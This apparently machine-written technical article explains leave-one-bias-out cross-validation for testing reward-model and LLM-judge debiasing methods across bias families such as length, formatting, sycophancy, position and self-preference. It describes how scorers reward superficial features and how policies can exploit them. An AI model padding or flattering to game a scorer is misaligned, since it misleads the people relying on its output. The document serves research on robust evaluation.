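# Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation for reward model debiasing methods

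## What the test withholds, and why ordinary held-out data is not enough

Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation tests whether a method for reducing bias in reward models and AI judges also works on a kind of bias that played no part in its development. These systems score the output of language models, and they tend to favour features that have little to do with quality, such as length, bulleted lists or flattery. Researchers have devised many methods for correcting one or more of these preferences. To run the test, the developers set aside one whole family of biases, build the method with the other families, and measure its effect on the family they set aside. They then repeat this with each family in turn.

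### Reward models and judges

Developers usually train a language model partly on human preferences. A person, or sometimes another model, marks the better of two responses to a prompt, producing a preference pair with a chosen and a rejected response. Developers fit a scalar reward model, which gives a single score to one prompt and response, to a large collection of these pairs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, which attaches a small linear layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into one number.

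The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it sets the probability that the chosen one wins to

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

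$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability or the loss, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

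The loss does not account for why people chose a response. If they pick the longer response more often than not, the model can lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in a widely used training set, where annotators chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer had list-style formatting. More data of the same kind may not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions fit the same preferences, and that under some of them an irrelevant feature looks just like a relevant one.

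A generative judge is a language model that reads one or more responses and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. It needs no scoring layer, only a prompt with instructions, the user's question and the answers. The judge prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but such instructions do not remove preferences based on these features.

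Both kinds of scorer also affect what language models write. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In policy training, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the "policy") so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. If a scorer gives too much credit for bold type, both methods will produce responses that use it, because, as *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) observes, manipulating a response's format is usually easier than improving its quality.

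### Superficial biases and debiasing

A scorer has a superficial bias when its verdict shifts with a feature irrelevant to the task while the quality of the responses stays the same. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) separates this from plain judgment error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made a mistake about quality that involves no change of tone or layout. The distinction matters for testing because a method that only improves a judge's arithmetic has not debiased it.

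Bharadwaj and colleagues use one question about the health benefits of regular exercise to illustrate several biases. For length, they pair a one-sentence answer with a padded version, which a biased scorer rates higher. For list formatting, they write the same three benefits as a sentence and as a numbered list. For sycophancy, the second version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the question.

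Position bias requires two answers side by side, with the judge picking whichever comes first. A scalar reward model that reads one response at a time cannot have this form of the bias, though Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that such models react to answer order within a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. For example, model A shows self-preference if it picks its own answer over an equally good one from model B. The main difficulty is establishing that the answers are equally good, because a judge may also prefer its own text when that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes. Style may also be part of the explanation, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) includes an attempt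 to reduce self-preference through response style.

Superficial features are not always easy to identify. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. Their definition is relative to a particular distribution of responses, so a feature can be spurious in one distribution but not in another. For example, extra length may be padding in a reply about exercise but add substance to a mathematical proof. The direction of a bias can also vary. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise long answers.

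Debiasing is any change to the data, the training, the model's internals or the prompt that makes the verdict less responsive to such a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues add training pairs in which the padded or flattering version is labelled "rejected". Fein and colleagues find the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, verbose answers from concise ones, and subtract it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that the reward for a response stays the same whatever value the irrelevant factor takes. To approximate this, they sort responses into bins, by length for example, and penalise the model when the distribution of rewards differs between bins.

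All of these methods start from a named bias, and the list of named biases is unlikely to be complete. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) say they test on biases they did not train against because it is hard to predict which ones will arise after deployment.

### From held-out examples to held-out groups

Ordinary cross-validation splits a dataset at random into k equal parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The average of the k results estimates how well the model will do on new examples from the same source.

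Random splits cause problems when examples come in groups. If a dataset contains medical scans from ten hospitals, a random split spreads each hospital's scans across all the parts, so in every round the model has already trained on scans from the hospitals in the test set. The average score then doesn't measure how well the model will do at an eleventh hospital. Leave-one-group-out cross-validation instead holds out all the scans from one hospital in each round and tests the model on them.

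Researchers use the same method in domain generalisation, the study of models that must work under conditions absent from their training data. Their groups are called "domains", such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to choose a model's settings. The first uses a validation set pooled from parts of each training domain, which assumes that the test data will resemble the training data. The second uses data from the test domain itself; Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it valid for benchmarking. The third is leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. For each choice of settings, it trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and averages the models' accuracies on the domains they missed. The settings with the best average are then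 used to retrain on all the training domains. This method assumes that training and test domains are drawn from the same wider distribution of domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also hold out one domain for their final tests and train on the rest, repeating this for every domain in a dataset.

Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation uses that final rotation with bias families instead of domains. A bias family is a group of superficial features treated as one kind of bias and withheld together. Each fold, or round of the test, withholds one family and uses the others for development.

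The assumption about a wider distribution also carries over, but it fits less well here. Length, flattery and position are on the list because somebody noticed them, not because they were drawn at random from a population of possible biases. An average over folds is therefore a fair guide to the next bias only if that bias is roughly like the ones people have already found.

### New prompts are not new biases

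Suppose a developer corrects a reward model by subtracting a fixed amount for every hundred words, and tunes the amount on 5,000 prompts with padded answers. The developer then tries a thousand new prompts on other subjects and finds that padding no longer raises the score. The correction has rightly passed an ordinary held-out test. The same model then scores an answer that opens by congratulating the user on an insightful question. The compliment adds about ten words, so the correction subtracts a tenth of the fixed amount. Any bonus the model gave to flattery otherwise remains, and testing more prompts with padded answers would not have revealed it.

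A published reward model shows a similar gap. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model, FsfairX, on data meant to counter several biases, but not formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues then gave both models pairs of responses that were identical except for a list. The original model scored the version with the list higher 68.5% of the time, and the debiased model did so 84% of the time. An unbiased model would be near 50%. The preference for bold type, which the data also didn't target, fell. Debiasing can therefore strengthen or weaken a bias it doesn't target, so a developer has to measure the effect.

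Debiasing evaluations often use new prompts but the same biases as in training. Zhou and colleagues took their training and test prompts from different datasets and used different language models to write the biased versions, but both sets used the same taxonomy of twelve bias types, so their results concern known biases on new prompts. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats unseen subjects and unseen forms of bias as separate dimensions of generalisation. Chua and colleagues likewise report separate figures for the bias they trained on, measured on new tasks, and for biases they held out. A fold should change both the prompts and the bias, because a familiar prompt can make an unfamiliar bias look easy.

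### Three designs

Researchers have tested debiasing on absent families in more than one way. With four families, the main designs look like this:

| Design | Families used in development | Families tested |
|---|---|---|
| Full rotation, fold 1 | lists, sycophancy, position | length |
| Full rotation, fold 2 | length, sycophancy, position | lists |
| Full rotation, fold 3 | length, lists, position | sycophancy |
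| Full rotation, fold 4 | length, lists, sycophancy | position |
| One family to the rest | sycophancy | length, lists, position |
| No family named | none | all four |

In full rotation, which is leave-one-bias-out cross-validation proper, every bias family takes a turn as the test. This comes closest to the position of a developer who knows about several biases, has trained against all of them, and worries about the next one. The results show which families a method can debias without having seen them and which it misses, and a method cannot look good through a lucky choice of test family. Full rotation requires one complete development run per family. The results are also not fully independent, since any two of the four folds above share two of their three development families.

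Training on one family and testing on the rest takes much less compute. Chua and colleagues trained a model against a single form of sycophancy, in which the user suggests an answer, and tested it on eight other biases. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang and colleagues trained only against bandwagon bias, in which a model is swayed by a claim that most people favour some answer, and tested on appeals to authority, distracting text and answer order. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) trained a critic model on four bias types and tested it on three new ones, but did not also train on those three and test on the original four.

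A good result in this design shows that training on that particular source can protect against those targets. It doesn't show whether training on authority would protect against bandwagon claims. Twelve families make 132 ordered pairs of source and target, and an experiment with one source covers eleven of them. A bad result is harder to interpret, because training on several families might have worked even though training on one did not.

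In the last design, the developers name no bias family. For Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model lists the qualities that ought to decide the verdict. Training then uses pairs that differ in one of those qualities, along with pairs labeled "tie" that differ only in other respects. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), also needs no labels for the irrelevant factors, whereas developers must choose what to sort by when they use the binning method of Wang and colleagues in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. In principle, every family is therefore new to a method of this kind, and a single training run is enough to test them all.

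Two things weaken that reading. First, no version of the method was developed with flattery included, so if flattery survives, the method may not extend to it, or flattery may be hard to remove by any method. Second, developers can use a bias family without naming it. Crome's "tie" pairs vary surface features while keeping the content the same, and those features very likely include length and layout. Developers who choose settings by their score on a bias benchmark have also used the families in that benchmark, even if the training data did not include them.

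## How to build the folds

Developers build the folds by listing the bias families, writing test pairs for each one, checking the pairs, and deciding what to keep out of development in each fold. They should finish the first three steps before they train anything, because once they have seen early results, they can easily redraw a family or rewrite a test so that it happens to suit the method.

### Listing the families

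A workable list has five families: length, formatting, sycophancy, position and self-preference. Formatting includes lists, bold type, headings and emojis. Each family needs a written definition because its boundaries are often unclear. Sycophancy, for example, has at least two forms. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote flattering responses that praise the user's question, whereas Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour an answer because the user suggested it. A developer who counts only praise as sycophancy could train a method on agreement, test it on praise and report success on a supposedly new family.

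Zhou and colleagues offer a longer list. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, sorts twelve bias types into four categories according to where the irrelevant cue sits:

| Category | Where the cue sits | Bias types |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Wording and layout of a response | length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness |
| Context | Text around the responses | bandwagon, superficial reflection |
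| Presentation | Order of the responses | position |
| Diversity | Identity cues in a response | gender, race |

"Beauty" means attractive formatting, so a preference for lists belongs in that category. Authority bias is a preference for citations, and concreteness bias is a preference for figures and technical terms. In superficial reflection, a judge favours the second of two answers because a phrase between them ("wait, wait, wait") makes it look like a considered revision of the first.

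The table includes four of the five families, but developers have to build tests for self-preference separately. The categories would make poor folds because superficial quality contains length, formatting and sycophancy, so withholding it would remove three of the five families from development at once.

Twelve separate folds would cause the opposite problem, because some bias types overlap. The test for superficial reflection puts the better answer first, so training on it discourages a judge from picking the second answer. This partly trains the judge on position, so a developer who withholds position should withhold superficial reflection too. The other types, such as authority and gender, can go into development in every fold or in none. If only some folds include them, a difference between two folds may come from the extra data.

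### Tests for judges and for scalar models

Length, formatting and sycophancy show up in a single response to a prompt, so the same pairs can test both kinds of scorer. Position and self-preference need separate tests. Zhou and colleagues test scalar models on nine of their twelve bias types, leaving out position, bandwagon and superficial reflection, which all require two responses side by side.

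Fein and colleagues tested for position bias by putting the answer options in the prompt. In one version, the prompt lists four options, labelled A to D, and the researchers move the correct option through all four positions. In the other, the prompt gives the options in a sentence, with the correct one first or last. The reward model scores each option as a response, and the researchers record how often the correct one scores highest. All five reward models they tried were sensitive to order. On school mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

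This bias depends on the order of options in the user's question, whereas a generative judge's bias depends on the order of the answers it compares. A method could remove one and leave the other, so it makes little sense to average the two results.

A self-preference test for a generative judge pairs the judge's own answer with an equally good one from another model, so developers have to create new pairs for every judge they test. A scalar reward model has no answers of its own to prefer because it doesn't generate text. The nearest equivalent is a preference for the style of certain language models.

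Fein and colleagues measured this by calculating how probable a response is under one language model, then subtracting the median for a panel of other models. The difference is high when the response is typical of that model. They correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 responses for each of ten language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Such a correlation does not necessarily show bias, because if a model with a recognisable style also writes better answers, an unbiased reward would correlate with that style too.

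Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use human votes to account for quality. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and it turns their votes into an Elo rating for each model. If model O has rating $E_O$ and a reference model R has rating $E_R$, the expected share of wins for O is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}.$$

The researchers compare this with $\hat P$, the share of wins that the reward model's scores give to O, and define the mismatch degree as

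$$\text{MD} = \left|\frac{\hat P - P}{\max(P,\,1-P)}\right|.$$

Suppose O is rated 100 points above R. People should then prefer O 64% of the time. If the reward model scores O higher 90% of the time, the mismatch degree is 0.26 / 0.64, or about 0.41. Zhu and colleagues found a mismatch degree of 0.64 when a widely used Skywork reward model was used to compare a small Gemma model, tuned on preference data, with GPT-4o-mini. The mismatch degree makes a better fold than the correlation because there is an outside standard for how often each model should win. That standard comes from human votes, though, and voters may themselves favor emojis or long answers.

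### Writing the test pairs

JudgeBiasBench uses one procedure to write tests for many biases. Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs for each bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large set of response pairs with human labels. For every bias except length, they kept only pairs in which the rejected response was at most twice as long as the chosen one. Without this cap, a judge that picks longer answers might seem biased toward flattery or citations.

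They then added the bias. For the seven superficial quality types, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) rewrote both responses. It weakened or removed the feature in the chosen response and added it to the rejected one, under instructions to leave everything else unchanged. In one example, the question is which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. In the length version, the correct answer is only an inequality, while the wrong answer adds a remark about having examined the decimals in detail.

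The other bias types don't need this kind of rewriting. For bandwagon bias, the researchers added a statement that most people prefer the rejected response. For superficial reflection, they inserted the reflective phrase between the two responses. For position bias, they put the rejected response first. For gender and race, they began the chosen response with a short identity statement, such as "I am a woman".

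Rewriting both responses makes the test more demanding but the result harder to interpret, because a verdict may flip either when one response loses the feature or when the other gains it. Keeping all four texts makes it possible to separate these effects. The texts form two counterfactual pairs, each with two versions of a response that differ in one superficial feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. For example, a reward model's score for the better answer might drop from 3.0 to 2.6 when the rewriter trims it, while its score for the worse answer rises from 2.0 to 2.9 when the rewriter pads it. The worse answer now scores higher, and padding accounts for 0.9 of the 1.3-point swing.

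A bigger problem is that JudgeBiasBench always gives the attractive feature to the worse response, so a scorer that penalises the feature passes easily. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise long answers. One of these preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. JudgeBiasBench's length test would miss this, because its verbose answer is the wrong one. Its position test moves the better answer from first place to second, so it also detects bias in only one direction, a preference for the first answer. A fold should therefore also include mirror-image pairs, in which the better response has the feature, so that a method that overcorrects doesn't look like a complete success.

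Zhou and colleagues applied their length cap when they sampled the pairs, before the rewriting. Adding citations or praise usually adds words, so developers can check the length ratio again afterwards. They can also use the same prompts for every family, since with separate samples some of the difference between two folds may come from the prompts.

### Checking the pairs

A rewrite can change which response is better. Zhou and colleagues give an example from their training data in which the user writes "I want to argue with you" and the chosen response politely offers a debate. The language model, asked for a response with attractive formatting, produced a well-organised and informative guide to arguing. This guide was better than the chosen response, so a judge would have been right to prefer it.

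To catch such cases in the benchmark, a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) compared the two responses again after the bias was added. The researchers kept a pair only if the model's choice matched the original human preference. They applied this filter to the rewritten types and to gender and race, but not to bandwagon, superficial reflection or position, which kept all 500 pairs. The filtered types kept between 291 pairs (length) and 397 pairs (sentiment) each, and the finished benchmark has 4,504 pairs.

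The filter probably removed many pairs whose original labels were debatable, as well as bad rewrites. It discarded 173 of the 500 gender pairs and 203 of the 500 race pairs, although a short prefix is very unlikely to have changed which response was better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the unaltered pairs fits this explanation. It matched the human label on 95% of the gender pairs, which had passed the filter, and on 74% of the bandwagon pairs, which had not gone through it. The filter may also have discarded some pairs because an injected bias changed the filter model's judgment, which would make the remaining test easier.

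Every family should therefore go through the same filter. Also running it on the unaltered pairs would separate debatable labels from faulty rewrites. The filter model should come from a different developer than the judge under test, or the two may share blind spots. The choice of filter matters quite a lot. When Zhou and colleagues checked their training data with a second verifier from another model family, the two verifiers agreed on 83.7% of instances, so the result for about one instance in six depended on which model did the checking.

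People should also check a sample. Two PhD students who work on language models examined 100 of the rewritten benchmark pairs that had passed the filter. They found that the feature was present in 95% of the pairs and that, leaving that feature aside, the originally preferred response was still better in 97%. But these totals cover seven bias types, with only 12 to 16 pairs each. For sycophancy, the injection succeeded in 13 of 16 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 93%. Because a fold gives a separate result for each family, each family needs its own check. With 100 pairs per family, an observed success rate of 95% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 89% to 98%.

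Better rewriting reduces how much has to be filtered out. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model first find the exact words that carry a feature and then edit around those words. It compared this two-step approach with directly asking for the feature to be added or removed, using 50 response pairs and a language model that graded each edit from 1 to 10. The two-step approach scored 9.6 for adding a feature and 9.3 for removing one, compared with 9.4 and 8.0 for the direct request. Removal seems to be harder, and the JudgeBiasBench procedure removes a feature from every chosen response it rewrites.

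### What to keep out of development

Withholding a family means removing it from everything that shapes the method. If the family is length, developers need to go through the following:

- Training pairs. Any pair written to contrast a concise answer with a padded one has to go.
- Augmentations. These include steps that shorten, pad or balance responses by length. A length cap like the one in JudgeBiasBench is fine in the test pairs, but it is a length control if developers also use it on training data for the other families.
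- Rewriting prompts. The prompt that He and colleagues use for editing responses asks the model to preserve length and style. Such an instruction carries knowledge of two families into data about a third.
- Judge instructions and worked examples. A prompt that tells a judge to ignore length names the withheld bias, and so may example verdicts. Zhou and colleagues began the training of their generative judge with reasoning written by GPT-4o for 100 instances of each bias.
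- Attribute lists and labels, such as a column that records which response is longer.
- Probes, meaning directions in a model's internal activations that developers compute from labelled examples of the bias.
- Validation sets and benchmark scores, if developers use them to choose settings, select a checkpoint or decide when to stop.
- The designers' own knowledge of the family.

When length is the held-out bias, developers must decide whether to control for it in the augmentations and rewriting prompts they use for other biases. If they hold length constant while writing flattering responses, they are using what they know about length. If they don't, the flattering responses will tend to be longer, and a method that learns to mark them down may also learn to mark down length. Leaving length uncontrolled is closer to the real situation, since nobody controls for a bias they haven't noticed.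 Developers can then measure how much the responses in each training pair differ in length and publish that figure with the result.

Some routine training steps reduce bias even though they aren't usually thought of as debiasing. For instance, many pipelines shuffle the order of the two answers, which works against position bias. Developers can keep such a step during the position fold if the baseline has it too, because the comparison then shows only what the method adds. The starting model may also have been debiased already. Fein and colleagues note that several recent reward models come from data curated to remove a preference for long answers. No fold can undo that, but developers can measure each result against the starting model.

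Designers cannot remove their own knowledge of the held-out bias from a fold. Someone who has read about length bias for years may choose an architecture because it handles length well, even if the fold contains no length data. It helps to fix the method and the range of settings before the first fold, and to apply the same recipe to every bias family. A separate team can also write the test pairs. Even so, rotating through five well-known biases will probably make a method look somewhat better than it is, because its designers knew about all five.

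### Methods that need the bias named

How much there is to remove depends on what a method needs to know. The most demanding methods need a label for the bias on every training pair. One of them is DIR, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, apply to scalar reward models. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, which is zero when the two are independent. DIR tries to maximise

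$$I(w;\,x,y,\bar y) - \lambda\, I(w;\,b),$$

where $w$ is the winner that the reward model predicts, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two responses, $b$ is the bias label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the debiasing. The prediction should reveal a lot about the content of the responses and little about the label. For length, the label records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

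Neither quantity is practical to compute directly, so DIR uses approximations. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss takes care of the first term. For the second, a small classifier $q$ tries to predict the label from $h$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. In a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid h_i)\Big].$$

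The estimate compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well it predicts labels drawn from the whole batch. If half the pairs have each label, the estimate is 1.1 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and zero when it gives a probability of 0.5. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails.

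Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting, each time with labels for the bias in question. In the formatting experiment, they planted a small number of training pairs that favoured bold type or lists. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version of a response 89% of the time, compared with 51% for the DIR model. The result is impressive, but DIR was trained with labels for that bias. In a length fold, the developers would delete the longer-or-shorter labels and the classifier that predicts them. The objective would then have no term for length, so any effect on length would have to come from the overlap between length and the remaining labels.

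Probes also start from labelled examples, such as verbose and concise answers. When Fein and colleagues remove several biases together, they first adjust the directions so that no two overlap. If developers adjust all five directions together, starting with length, and then discard length, the other four will have lost whatever they shared with it. The fold would then understate how much removing those four reduces length bias. Developers should therefore recompute the set of directions in each fold, without the withheld family.

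CHARM, a method from Zhu and colleagues, targets a model rather than a feature. It chooses a model whose answers the reward model overrates, adds a fixed offset to that model's scores so that its win rate matches the Elo ratings, and retrains the reward model on the corrected preferences. The self-preference fold has to leave out both the offset and the ratings. The formatting fold also needs care, because CHARM reversed a formatting preference even though its correction doesn't refer to formatting. Among the pairs used for retraining, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen as in rejected responses before the correction, and 0.6 times as often after it.

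### Methods that name no bias

Crome, the causal-rubric method, has no bias labels to delete, but any of its "tie" pairs with one long and one short version trains the reward model on length. Developers can create a length fold by dropping the tie pairs whose responses differ much in length and removing any mention of length from the prompt that generates the pairs.

CARD is harder to classify. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a prompt and response arise from hidden factors, some of them spurious, and proves two results about when the non-spurious factors can be recovered from data.

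The first result requires a surrogate, an observed variable that stands for the bias, such as response length or the presence of a flattering phrase. The spurious factors are those that depend on the surrogate. The result is that a model can recover the factors independent of the surrogate, up to an invertible transformation, if the surrogate takes at least two values and the spurious factors vary enough with it. This means the learned representation contains the same information as the true factors, perhaps in another form.

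The second result relies on several annotators instead of a surrogate, and assumes that each one's judgments depend linearly on some of the hidden factors. Under further conditions on how much the factors and the annotators vary, the method can recover the factors that all the annotators share. These are exactly the legitimate factors if every annotator cares about all of them and no spurious factor influences everyone. Suppose three annotators all value accuracy, but one also likes long answers, another likes flattery and the third likes lists. The method can isolate accuracy, the only factor they share, without knowing the three biases. If all three like long answers, the method can't distinguish length from accuracy.

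Only the second result covers a bias that nobody has named. Its last condition is demanding, because a preference that most people share is the kind that ends up in preference data. The working version of CARD relies on the first result. It learns a compressed, two-part representation of each text, penalises any dependence between one part and the surrogate, and trains the reward model on that part alone. Ng and colleagues tested it on text with a planted flattering phrase and on text with a planted link between the topic and sentiment of product reviews. On the flattery test, its worst-case accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. Both tests used a surrogate for the planted bias, so CARD belongs with DIR when building folds.

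The first result guarantees that every factor independent of the surrogate is kept. If the surrogate is flattery and length is independent of flattery, length counts as legitimate information and stays in. The theory therefore predicts no improvement on a withheld bias unless that bias is related to one of the named ones.

### Methods that discover biases

RewardExplainer, the system built by He and colleagues, looks for biases in a given reward model and then trains against them. A language model called the explainer reads two responses that the reward model scored differently and proposes plain-language reasons for the difference, such as "restates the user's situation". Another model adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the other's falls. The researchers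 train the explainer to prefer passing explanations to failing ones.

They then applied it to 50 response pairs scored by one reward model and found six suspected biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise-sounding uncertainty. To remove these biases, they rewrote rejected responses to include the six features and fine-tuned the reward model on the results. They repeated the debiasing with two other reward models. The largest gain on JudgeBiasBench was from 62.6 to 70.4, while the same amount of ordinary preference data brought that model to 65.1. The smallest gain was under one point.

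These results don't test the explainer on unseen biases, even though it searched without a list of categories, because its training data included two collections of known reward-model failures. One of them, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, covers biases including length, lists and sycophancy. After the search, another language model filtered the candidates and kept those that looked unrelated to quality. To withhold length, the developers would have to remove length examples from both collections, retrain the explainer, and check the filter's prompt.

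They would also have to decide what to do if the explainer finds length anyway. Deleting the discovery tests whether training on the other discovered biases carries over to length. Keeping it tests the whole system, including its ability to find a bias that nobody pointed out. The second version is closer to how developers would use such a system, but it probably overstates how well the system would find a bias that is new to everyone, because the language models that propose and filter the explanations have very likely read about length bias. Developers should say which version they ran, and ideally run both.

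### The five folds

In each row of the table below, the other four families remain available for development. A method for both kinds of scorer needs a separate run for each kind.

| Withheld family | Test for a generative judge | Test for a scalar reward model | Also keep out of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Concise and padded versions of the same answer, with padding on the better answer in half the pairs | The same pairs, scored one response at a time | Length caps and penalties, longer-or-shorter labels, verbosity probes, instructions to preserve length |
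| Formatting | Plain prose against lists, bold type, headings or emojis, in both directions | The same pairs, scored one response at a time | Format labels, style rules in rewriting prompts, tie pairs that differ in layout |
| Sycophancy | Neutral answers against answers that praise the user or endorse the user's claim, whether right or wrong | The same pairs, scored one response at a time | Planted phrases of agreement, sycophancy labels, training prompts in which the user suggests an answer |
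| Position | The same two answers in both orders | The correct option in each place within the prompt's list of options | Superficial reflection pairs, instructions to ignore order, shuffling that the baseline lacks |
| Self-preference | The judge's own answer against an equally good one from another model | One model's win rate over another, compared with the rate that human votes predict | Score offsets based on Elo ratings, labels for which model wrote a response, pairs selected by author |

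## How to tune and score a method without seeing the withheld family

Most debiasing methods have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty, the share of bias data in the training mix, or when to stop training. Developers can keep the withheld family out of these choices by using nested loops. The outer loop withholds a family for the final test, and the inner loop withholds one more family at a time to choose the settings.

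### Why the test family can't choose the settings

The best of several noisy results usually looks better than it really is. Suppose six settings have no effect on length bias, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3 points. The best of the six will show a gain of nearly 4 points on average.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how misleading this can be. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and two classes that did not differ, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate. They then tuned a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, by cross-validation. The cross-validation error of the best settings was below 30% on 38% of the datasets. When they repeated the tuning inside each round of an outer cross-validation, the estimate was close to the true error.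 *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces this earlier idea to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

Research on domain generalisation has had the same problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to ignore unreliable cues, on handwritten digits whose colour is an unreliable cue. When they chose settings on the test domain, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%. When they chose settings on the training domains, the two methods reached 51.8% and 52.0% respectively. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating a method as incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings, and labelling any result whose settings were chosen on the test domain.

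### The nested procedure

With five families and six candidate settings, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Set aside the test pairs for one family, say length.
2. Withhold another family, say formatting. Develop the method on the remaining three with each of the six settings, and measure how much each version reduces formatting bias.
3. Do the same with sycophancy, position and self-preference in place of formatting, so that each setting has four results.
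4. Choose the setting with the best average, ignoring any that lowers accuracy on unaltered pairs by more than a limit fixed in advance.
5. Develop the method again with that setting, using all four families other than length.
6. Test it once on length.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with each of the other families set aside.

The five folds may end up with different settings, which is fine because they test the whole recipe, including the rule for choosing settings. But step 6 should happen only once. If developers see a poor result on length, change the method and try again, length becomes a development family and they need a new family for the test.

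Some settings apply to only one bias. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks a named feature, and replace that activity with its median value. They choose the number of neurons for each of five biases from seven options, which gives 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. An automatic search scored 100 of these on 500 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse responses. A fold that withholds length must exclude both the length neurons and their setting, which leaves 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations.

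### What the runs cost

Each outer fold needs 24 inner runs (four families times six settings) and one final run. For five folds, that makes

$$5 \times (4 \times 6 + 1) = 125 \text{ runs.}$$

Nearly half of these are duplicates. Withholding length and then formatting leaves the same three families for training as withholding formatting and then length. One model can therefore serve both folds: its result on formatting helps choose the settings for the length fold, and its result on length helps choose them for the formatting fold. Five families make ten such pairs, so the number of distinct runs is

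$$10 \times 6 + 5 = 65.$$

A script should do the choosing, so that nobody sees the length results while still deciding on the settings for the length fold.

Computing demands like these have discouraged researchers before. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) needed 61 experiments to choose settings on five image datasets by leaving out domains, and observes that papers on recent methods rarely report such results. The benchmark *OoD-Bench* (2021) dropped this way of choosing settings, partly because of the computation required and partly because it leaves too little training data when there are few domains.

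There are cheaper options:

| How each fold chooses its settings | Distinct runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the four development families | 30 | Favours settings that suit known biases |
| One fixed validation family per fold | 35 | Depends heavily on which family it is |
| Every development family in turn | 65 | Trains the inner models on only three families |

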